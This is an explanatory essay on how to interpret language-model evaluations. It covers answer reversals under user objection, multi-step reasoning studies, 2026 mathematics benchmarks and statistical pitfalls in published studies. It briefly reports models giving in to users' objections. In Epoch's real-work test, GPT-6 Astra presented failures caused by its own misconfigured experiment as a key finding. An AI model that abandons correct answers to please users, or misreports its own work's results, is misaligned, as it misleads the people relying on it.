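A user's objection is evidence, because people presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. How much it should count depends on how likely the answer was to be right in the first place. If that probability is p, and users object to a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the probability after an objection is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

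Suppose users object to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If an answer was 99% likely to be right, an objection lowers that to 95%. An answer that was 90% likely to be right drops to 64%, and one that was 60% likely drops to 23%. A model should keep the first two answers and reconsider the third.

The University of Arizona also found that all seven models gave in to objections more readily on obscure topics, which it attributes to a lack of training data. Models are more likely to be wrong about such topics too, so giving in may sometimes be reasonable. In a test, an objection isn't evidence of an error, because the tester disputes right answers on purpose, but nothing in the conversation shows this.

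How worrying a reversal is also depends on the kind of objection. A model that cannot search the web cannot check a fabricated study, and a careful person might also believe one. Bare disagreement gives much less reason to abandon a well-established fact, so the early reversals in the climate test are more worrying than those that followed the fabricated evidence.

A tester has to dispute wrong answers as well as right ones to tell whether a model is correcting its mistakes or just yielding to the user. In the following invented example, three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The user disputes every answer, suggesting a wrong answer when the model was right and the correct answer when it was wrong.

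| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned (out of 80) | 72 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong answers corrected (out of 20) | 18 | 0 | 15 |
| Right at the end (out of 100) | 26 | 80 | 87 |

Model A accepts whatever the user suggests nine times out of ten, so it would come first in a test that disputed only wrong answers. If the test disputed only right answers, Model B would come first because it never changes its answer. Only the combined test, which disputes both right and wrong answers, shows that Model C is the most useful of the three.

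In the University of Arizona's most favorable result, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. That could reflect good judgment, but, as the example suggests, a model that reversed every disputed answer would do just as well. The researchers also rated DeepSeek-R1 the easiest to persuade. Tan, Chin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by testing misleading arguments alongside valid corrections.

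Even the combined test needs a comparison without an objection, because an answer that varies by chance may change when the user asks for it again. If 10% of right answers change after a neutral request to repeat the answer and 25% change after an objection, the objection accounts for about 15 of those 25 percentage points. "Are you sure?" wouldn't work as the neutral request, since it implies doubt and a model may respond to it as an objection.

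## Questions that need several steps of reasoning

ChatGPT can recall that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it has to work out other answers from several facts or calculations. From 2023 to 2025, researchers reported several limits on language models' ability to answer such questions. Later models have passed most of those limits, and some of the limits came from how the researchers set up their tests.

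### Kinds of complex question

| What the question requires | Example | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linking facts | In which city did the author of *Frankenstein* die? | The author is Mary Shelley, and Shelley died in London |
| Counting | How many countries border Switzerland? | List all five, then count them |
| Comparing | Which has more moons, Earth or Mars? | Earth has one and Mars has two |
| Filtering | Which of Switzerland's neighbors use the euro? | List all five, then drop Liechtenstein |
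| Arithmetic | What is 47 × 86? | 3,760 + 282 = 4,042 |
| Planning | How do you move three stacked disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one? | Seven moves in the right order |

Researchers call a question multi-hop if answering it requires linking facts. Many questions mix several kinds of reasoning. For example, answering "How many of Switzerland's neighbors use the euro?" requires listing the neighbors, picking out those that use the euro and counting them.

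A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed. A model that answers that Switzerland has four neighbors may have left out Liechtenstein, or it may have listed all five and miscounted. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model took the steps. Many British novelists died in London, so a model could produce the first answer in the table from that pattern alone, without identifying who wrote *Frankenstein*.

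### How errors accumulate

As with all-k accuracy, a model that gets each step right with probability p has a p<sup>n</sup> chance of getting all n steps right, if the steps are independent. To have an even chance of getting them all right, it needs to be 93.3% accurate per step for 10 steps, 99.3% for 100 and 99.93% for 1,000.

Small improvements in accuracy per step can have large effects on long tasks. On a task of 100 steps, a model with 95% accuracy per step succeeds less than 1% of the time, while a model with 99.9% succeeds 90% of the time. An older model can therefore seem incapable of a long task that its successor usually completes, even though their accuracy per step differs by only about five percentage points.

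This calculation assumes that one mistake spoils everything after it, but a model may recover, by luck or by checking its work. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability ε when everything before it is right, and repairs an earlier mistake with probability c. Over a long task, the chance that the current result is right settles at

c / (c + ε)

If each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error (ε) and a 0.1% chance of repairing an earlier one (c), the result of a long calculation is right about 5% of the time. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used a bound of this form to argue that models almost always fail on long enough tasks. They derived a similar result for answers that combine many parallel calculations. The argument about long tasks assumes that c is much smaller than ε, which is reasonable for a model that never rechecks its earlier steps. If c is 20% instead,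 the result is right 91% of the time.

### ChatGPT's scores by kind of reasoning

Tan and colleagues, who tested the models' recall on about 190,000 questions, also sorted the questions by the reasoning they require. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column shows how many percentage points ChatGPT gained or lost when the researchers led it through each question in steps.

| Kind of reasoning | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 | Effect of steps on ChatGPT |
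|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 74.74 | 82.79 | +0.45 |
| Set operations | 70.00 | 79.70 | +7.82 |
| Filtering | 63.40 | 68.40 | +9.47 |
| Single fact | 54.00 | 74.14 | Not reported |
| Several facts about one thing | 47.43 | 60.91 | −1.41 |
| Multi-hop | 44.88 | 57.20 | −1.47 |
| Counting | 28.41 | 42.50 | +35.78 |

A set operation combines lists, for example to find the countries that border both Switzerland and Slovenia. Tan and colleagues call a question star-shaped when it combines several facts about one thing, for example by asking for a novelist who lived in Italy, married a poet and wrote about a scientist.

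The high score on comparison is probably due largely to the form of the questions. FLAN-T5, the open model from outside the GPT family, scored 72.13% on comparison, almost as high as ChatGPT, but only 41.00% on single facts and 10.68% on counting. A model with so much less knowledge should not do almost as well on comparison. If many of the questions name two candidates, as the one about Earth and Mars does, guessing would get about half of those right.

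ChatGPT did worse than its predecessor, text-davinci-003, on comparison, multi-hop and star-shaped questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that training for conversation may have reduced ChatGPT's ability to use context, but they did not test this explanation.

### Why harder questions got higher scores

Tan and colleagues also compared questions that require only one kind of reasoning with questions that require several. ChatGPT scored higher on questions that require several in five of the seven categories. On comparison questions, its accuracy was 31.48% with one kind of reasoning and 74.74% with several. On counting questions, the figures were 24.16% and 28.41%.

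These results do not show that ChatGPT does better on questions that need harder reasoning. The published figures for several kinds of reasoning are identical to ChatGPT's overall scores in the table above, so they probably cover all questions in each category, including the simple ones. Even if simple and multi-step questions were scored separately, they would differ in more than the number of steps. For example, some answers are easier to guess. Suppose a model can work out the answer to 30% of comparison questions and guesses on the rest. It scores about 30% if it has to name the highest mountain in a region, but about 65% if it has to choose between two mountains, because half of its guesses are right.

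Extra conditions can also give the answer away. "Which English novelist, who married a poet, wrote *Frankenstein*?" contains three conditions, but the title alone is enough to answer it. A fair test would add a step to an existing question and keep the same form of answer.

### Step-by-step prompting

For the step-by-step test, Tan and colleagues had the model consider information about the key nouns in a question before asking the question itself. This raised ChatGPT's score on counting by 35.78 points, probably because the model could list the items before counting them. For example, if it had already written down Switzerland's neighbors, it only had to count the names instead of producing the number without a list.

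The method did not help with multi-hop questions, perhaps because the missing fact often concerns something the question does not name. If a question asks where the person who wrote *Frankenstein* died, information about the book may include her name but not her place of death. ChatGPT's score fell by 1.47 points, too little to show that the method did harm. When the researchers only paraphrased questions, ChatGPT's answers changed between right and wrong 14% of the time. At that rate, chance alone would typically shift the score on 1,000 questions by about a point. However, three older OpenAI models also lost between 1.2 and 1.6 points, while GPT-4 gained 2.8.

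Current reasoning models write such steps without a special prompt.

### Thirty questions per category

Bang and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT on about 30 questions from each of several reasoning datasets. It averaged 63.41% correct across ten categories of reasoning, and they called it an unreliable reasoner.

ChatGPT correctly answered 8 of 30 questions (27%) from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly have been from 14% to 44%. The result suggests that ChatGPT was weak at linking facts, but it is too imprecise for a close comparison with other models.

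Bang and colleagues also found ChatGPT better at deduction, which draws conclusions that must follow from the facts, than at induction, which generalizes from examples. In one simple kind of inductive question, Lily is a white swan, Greg is also a swan, and the question is what color Greg is. ChatGPT got none of 30 of these right at first, usually because it replied that the text did not specify the answer. When prompted to make a reasonable inference, it got 20 right. The same change raised its deduction score from 19 to 28.

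ChatGPT's original reply about the swan was logically correct, since one swan being white does not prove that another is. The first score therefore measured whether ChatGPT treated the question as a request for a guess. The second score is better evidence that ChatGPT is weak at induction, although the deductive questions may have been easier.

*Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research* (2023) cited Bang and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT lacked mathematical, temporal and spatial reasoning, but also cited another evaluation that found ChatGPT good at arithmetic. Conclusions about "mathematical reasoning" can depend heavily on the questions used. The leading models no longer have the weakness in mathematics, but they still have some of the spatial weakness, mostly in questions about images.

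### Multiplication and other combined tasks

Dziri and colleagues chose three tasks that they could make gradually harder. The first was multiplying longer and longer numbers. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The third was choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without taking any two neighboring numbers.

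When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. With two four-digit numbers, GPT-4 was almost never right. A breakdown of each calculation into its intermediate results showed that the models often did individual steps correctly but failed to combine them.

Some digits of a product are easy to get without doing the whole multiplication. In 347 × 826 = 286,622, for example, the last digit must be 2 because 7 × 6 is 42, and a rough estimate gives the first digit. A model can learn these patterns and still get the middle digits wrong, so a partly correct answer is weak evidence that it did the whole multiplication.

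More training examples did not solve the problem. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it multiplied numbers of the lengths it had seen almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. They concluded that models match pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning a general procedure. They also gave a mathematical argument that this may be a limit of transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

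*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) showed that at least part of the limit came from the training method. GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller transformer, was trained to multiply with written steps, which were then gradually removed from the training examples. It learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Transformers can therefore learn such multiplication, though they may still have difficulty with numbers longer than those in their training examples.

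When ChatGPT can run code, the limit matters little to someone who needs to multiply numbers, because the code calculates the product exactly and the model only has to write the right code.

### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by Apple researchers, tested whether models understood school math problems or had memorised familiar patterns. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of math word problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Other versions added further steps or an irrelevant detail. Two of OpenAI's models scored as follows, in percent.

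| Version | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Original GSM8K | 95.2 | 94.9 |
| New names and numbers | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| Two additional clauses | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| An irrelevant detail | 63.1 | 77.4 |

In one question with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted those five.

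Mirzadeh and colleagues found no evidence of formal reasoning in the models they tested, and suggested that the models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Their results support this more strongly for small open models than for OpenAI's. GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.3 points when the numbers in the questions were changed, while some small open models lost far more. GPT-4o's score also varied between versions of the test, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for a model that gets 95 of 100 questions right.

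GPT-4o's score fell seven points with the two additional clauses, which would fit a success rate of about 96% on each new clause. This looks more like accumulating errors than a sudden inability to reason. The reasoning model o1-preview scored about one point lower than on the original questions.

The strongest evidence comes from the questions with irrelevant details. A pupil might also leave out the small kiwis, assuming that the teacher mentioned them for a reason, and without human scores on the same questions it is hard to tell how unusual the mistake is. Still, the question contains no instruction to leave them out. Showing models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem without the distracting detail barely helped.

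Later models score almost perfectly on the original GSM8K, but its questions do not include such details, so those scores cannot settle the question. There is much stronger evidence against the broader claim that language models cannot reason formally, since models now write long proofs that a computer can check.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple researchers made a similar claim about reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi (the disk puzzle from the first table) and a river crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. It mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart. Some of the tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini.

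On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but all the models failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although their output limits allowed longer ones. They still failed when given the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that these models might face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

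A widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the test was at fault. Alex Lawsen, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote it, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus listed as co-author. Lawsen later said the reply began as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve attention.

One issue was the length of the answers. Moving a tower of n disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move within a limit of about 64,000 tokens. The following table is based on ten tokens per move and a 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

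| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

The limit makes a full answer for 15 disks impossible, but it does not explain the failures at ten disks, where the models already scored about zero. But the last column shows that even a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would usually fail at ten disks. An all-or-nothing score cannot distinguish such a model from one that does not understand the puzzle.

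Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. Such programs are common online, and writing one shows that the models could state the procedure but not that they could carry it out move by move.

The other objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs of people cannot all cross under the rules in a boat with three seats, so the test counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure, and the results for them are meaningless. The error did not affect the smallest puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even with three pairs, which need only 11 trips.

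A later test partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, and models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when the researchers had them solve it in smaller stages.

Other researchers soon solved much larger towers by changing the procedure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports completing a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. The researchers asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer had come up clearly more often than any other. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested how well the system followed a plan, not whether it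 could find one. It showed that the collapse at ten disks came from having one model write a long sequence without checks.

Current models also plan better in less predictable tasks. In the video game Slay the Spire, a player makes a long series of strategic choices. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty.

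### Research mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests multi-step reasoning. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the first problems, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them in November 2024. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4. Its contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check.

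*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4 when that tier launched. Epoch's website suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%.

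Part of the rise in scores may come from corrections to FrontierMath. After OpenAI found more errors in it than expected, Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another seven. If the original key had the wrong answer for all 19, a perfect model would have scored only 62%. But those errors cannot explain a score as low as 5%, so most of the rise must come from better models.

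Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. His account is useful because FrontierMath marks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes find without a full argument. Epoch declared the tier saturated because some model had now solved each problem at least once, which is a weaker standard than one model solving all of them every time.

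Open problems are even stronger evidence, because no answer existed for a model to memorise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model helped to solve long-standing open problems before its release. Kelly and colleagues cite computer-checked progress by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The most famous result came in November 2026, when a competing model, Anthropic's Claude, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

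The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If a model wrote 76,000 lines with a 99.99% chance of getting each one right and never corrected any, its chance of producing a valid proof would be about one in 2,000. Long proofs are possible because the model can find and fix its errors with the checker's help, which raises c in the formula above.

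These results show that language models can carry out long, rigorous reasoning, but not that ChatGPT can solve any mathematical problem. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer test with 68 significant problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two, according to henry.

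A model that does well in mathematics does not necessarily do equally well at other work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its score of 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Failures on easy images and everyday work

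Humanity's First Exam showed that the same generation of models still fails some tasks that most people find easy, mainly those with images. A model may therefore solve a research problem in text but fail a simple question about a photograph because it misread the image before it began reasoning.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

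GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average score of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to replacing a person.

In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This conclusion would still be wrong even if every later calculation were correct. In another task, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic, although it had many examples of Epoch's simpler style.

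In November 2026, Hong repeated the evaluation with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about equal on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to rely on their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data center.

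The choice of tasks makes a complete failure somewhat more likely. Before the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always look difficult. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, whose standards may be higher than those of many employers.

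The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, was more impressed. After trying the model on practical tasks, it called it one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. Latent Space gave an overall impression of engineering work, whereas Epoch marked individual requirements across several kinds of work, so both judgments can be fair.

### Limits of a model, a test setup and the method

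Testing the same model in two ways can show whether a limit comes from the model or from the setup. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover. The organisation behind the test recorded 62.7% for Astra with its own standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system (EconoTimes, 2026). The 37-point gap depended on how the testers ran the model, but someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model.

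Giving different models the same test can show whether a limit is specific to one of them. When Apple's researchers added two clauses to each math problem, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost seven points but its o1-preview lost about one, so the larger loss was not a general limit of language models.

Showing a limit of the method itself takes more than experiments, because a better model or setup could always overturn their results. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a theoretical argument for such a limit. A transformer does a fixed number of rounds of calculation before it writes each token. Under widely accepted assumptions in computer science, a transformer that must answer immediately therefore cannot solve some simple problems once they are large enough, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. The limit disappears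 if the transformer can write enough intermediate steps before answering.

This theorem explains why a model may need to write out steps before it answers, but it does not guarantee that the steps will be right. A proof checker rejects false steps in mathematics, but no program checks whether the token limit in a research project like Epoch's was sensible, so either the model or a person has to find the mistake.

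## How much weight a published result deserves

Six checks help a reader decide how much to conclude from a published score for ChatGPT:

1. Find out which model the researchers tested, when, and with what settings.
2. Work out what the questions measure, and compare that with the conclusion.
3. Calculate what a trivial strategy would score, such as giving the same answer every time.
4. Count the separate questions and estimate the margin of error.
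5. Ask whether the model could have learned the questions or answers in training.
6. Compare the test with the use in question.

A study that news outlets around the world reported in March 2026 is a good one to practise on. Its raw numbers are useful, but people drew several wrong conclusions from them.

### ChatGPT and 719 business hypotheses

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could tell which hypotheses researchers had confirmed. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. A hypothesis might state, for example, that emotional advertising makes people more likely to buy a product. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They asked about each hypothesis ten times in identical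 words, in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in 2025 with GPT-5 mini.

| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all hypotheses | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers, unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with both right and wrong answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

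Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, called ChatGPT inconsistent because it was right all ten times on only 73% of the hypotheses. But the model, GPT-5 mini, was wrong all ten times on about half of the other 27%, and those answers were consistent too. Together, the two groups (72.9% and 13.9%) give a consistency of 86.8%, a figure that also appears in the paper. The answers varied on the remaining 13.2%, or about 95 hypotheses, which is still a lot for identical questions but about half of what the press release suggests.

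HealthDay's news story *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims* added another error by presenting the study as a warning for people who look up medical information, although every hypothesis in the study came from a business journal.

### The model and the date

Neither test used the strongest model of its time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 more than a year before the 2024 test, and GPT-5 mini is a smaller model than GPT-5. According to Washington State University, the researchers chose the free versions. That choice suits a study of what most people get, but the results don't show how far the technology had advanced. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by the time the results made headlines.

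Such delays are common, and in medicine they have grown. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. For those that named a model in the title or abstract, they measured the time from the newest named model's release to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months to 18. The median was three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and 21 months for randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance and usually count as the strongest evidence.

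The trials' choice of model family explains more of the difference than slow peer review does. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested a family that no longer received new releases, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Only half of the trials identified the version they tested, the lowest share for any type of empirical study. Some of the measured delay may therefore be an error, since a study that names only "ChatGPT" could have used a newer model than GPT-3.5.

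In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in papers trailed the best model available on the day of the test. They used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. They compared models on Epoch AI's benchmark index, which sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's best model was 10.5 points behind the best available, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

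The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the date of the test. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the gap to 14.8 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the gap was 3.5 points. The tested models were behind under every assumption, but perhaps by much less than the main figure.

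Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, which adds to the problem. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on models capable of reasoning state whether reasoning was on. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found GPT-5.5 the best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, and it sets a better example by limiting that finding to the prompts, settings, interfaces and dates of the test.

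A recently published study may have tested an old model. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked 40 studies and found that the median age of their newest models was 281 days at publication. Three of the studies were preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, and their newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Only three of the 40 studies had clearly repeated any of their tests with a successor model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures do not show how common the problem is.

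### What the questions measure

Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT the hypotheses but not the data, so it had to predict each study's result. A marketing expert would also get some of these predictions wrong, and the researchers did not test any experts for comparison. The published results used to grade ChatGPT's answers are uncertain too. A study can fail to confirm a true hypothesis because its sample was too small, and Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a published result does not guarantee that a hypothesis is true or false.

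They still conclude that ChatGPT's "conceptual intelligence" does not match its fluency. Part of their evidence is that, in both 2024 and 2025, it scored best on mediation hypotheses, in which one thing affects another through a third, and worst on moderation hypotheses, in which an effect depends on some condition. The researchers attribute this to weak conditional reasoning. But a model that nearly always answers "true" will also do best on whichever type has the largest share of confirmed hypotheses. Without those shares, readers cannot tell the two explanations apart.

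Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about the ability that a test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
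| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were open to dispute because they concerned something without an agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. The percentages in the table are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

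Bean, Kearns and colleagues give an example of how a ready-made test can mislead. The mathematics exam AIME does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Similarly, the school problems in GSM8K are a reasonable test of school mathematics but a weaker basis for claims about logical reasoning in general.

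Comparing several tests can help show what a benchmark measures. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models in similar ways (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If predicting business findings measures conceptual intelligence, models that do well on other reasoning tests should also do well at it, but two ChatGPT models are too few to check this.

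### What a trivial strategy would score

A program that always gives the same answer will score the percentage of questions for which that answer is correct. This percentage is called the base rate, and it was 100% in the 2023 test of prime numbers. Cicek and colleagues do not report how many of their 719 hypotheses had support, but their scores imply a minimum number.

Suppose GPT-5 mini correctly identified every supported hypothesis, and let s be the share of hypotheses with support. It got 16.4% of the unsupported ones right and 80% overall, so

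0.80 = s + (1 − s) × 0.164

This gives s = 0.76. If GPT-5 mini missed some of the supported hypotheses, s must be higher for the total to reach 80%. At least 76% of the hypotheses had support, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that much, which is about the same as GPT-3.5's 76.5% and at most four points below GPT-5 mini's 80%. If more than 80% had support, the program would have beaten both models.

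The following table shows the case most favorable to GPT-5 mini, for every 100 hypotheses.

| GPT-5 mini's answer | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 76 | 20 | 96 |
| "False" | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Cicek and colleagues did try to allow for guessing. They report a chance-adjusted accuracy of 60%, based on Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

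kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The 60% comes from setting chance agreement at 50%, since (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. But chance agreement would be 50% only if half of the hypotheses had support or ChatGPT answered "true" half the time, and neither was the case.

In the table, 76% of the hypotheses have support and GPT-5 mini answers "true" 96% of the time. Random answers in that proportion would be right about 74% of the time, with 73% coming from "true" answers (0.76 × 0.96) and 1% from "false" answers (0.24 × 0.04). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. It falls as the share of supported hypotheses rises, reaching about 0.09 at 85%. GPT-5 mini's kappa was therefore at most 0.23, and the same method gives at most 0.13 for GPT-3.5.

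ChatGPT did much worse by this measure than the headlines suggested. However, this measures how well it told supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, not how often it was right.

The base rate could also explain why results for the same hypotheses in 2024 and 2025 had a correlation of 0.77. Cicek and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that the model's reasoning had hardly changed, but two models that nearly always answer "true" would be right and wrong about mostly the same hypotheses, however differently they reasoned.

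The strong bias towards "true" remains after all these corrections. GPT-5 mini accepted 83.6% of the unsupported hypotheses. This may not be sycophancy, since "true" is a sensible guess about a hypothesis from a journal when at least three in four are supported. A model also has to answer "true" whether it is 55% or 95% confident. Asking for a probability would have shown how confident it was.

For someone checking an idea, the effect of the bias matters more than its cause. In the most favorable case, 79% of the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini called true had support (76 out of 96), compared with 76% of all the hypotheses, so an answer of "true" added almost nothing to the base rate.

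### How large the sample is

A test uses a sample of all the questions that the researchers could have asked, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n questions is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points on 100 questions and about 3 on 719. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

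Repeating a question reduces the effect of chance on that question but doesn't show how the model would do on others, so it does not enlarge the sample in this sense. Cicek and colleagues collected 7,190 answers a year, ten for each hypothesis. Putting 7,190 into the formula gives a margin of less than one point, which is too small because it treats repeated answers about one hypothesis as if they were answers to different questions.

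Even 719 overstates the effective sample size, because the hypotheses came from only 127 articles, an average of 5.7 each. Hypotheses from the same article share a topic and often the same data. If an article's sample was too small to detect the effects, several of its hypotheses may have failed together, and a model that always answers "true" would get all of those wrong. Each additional hypothesis from an article therefore adds less information than one from a new article.

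The effect depends on the correlation r between results from the same article. If every article supplied m hypotheses, a sample of n hypotheses would be as informative as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones.

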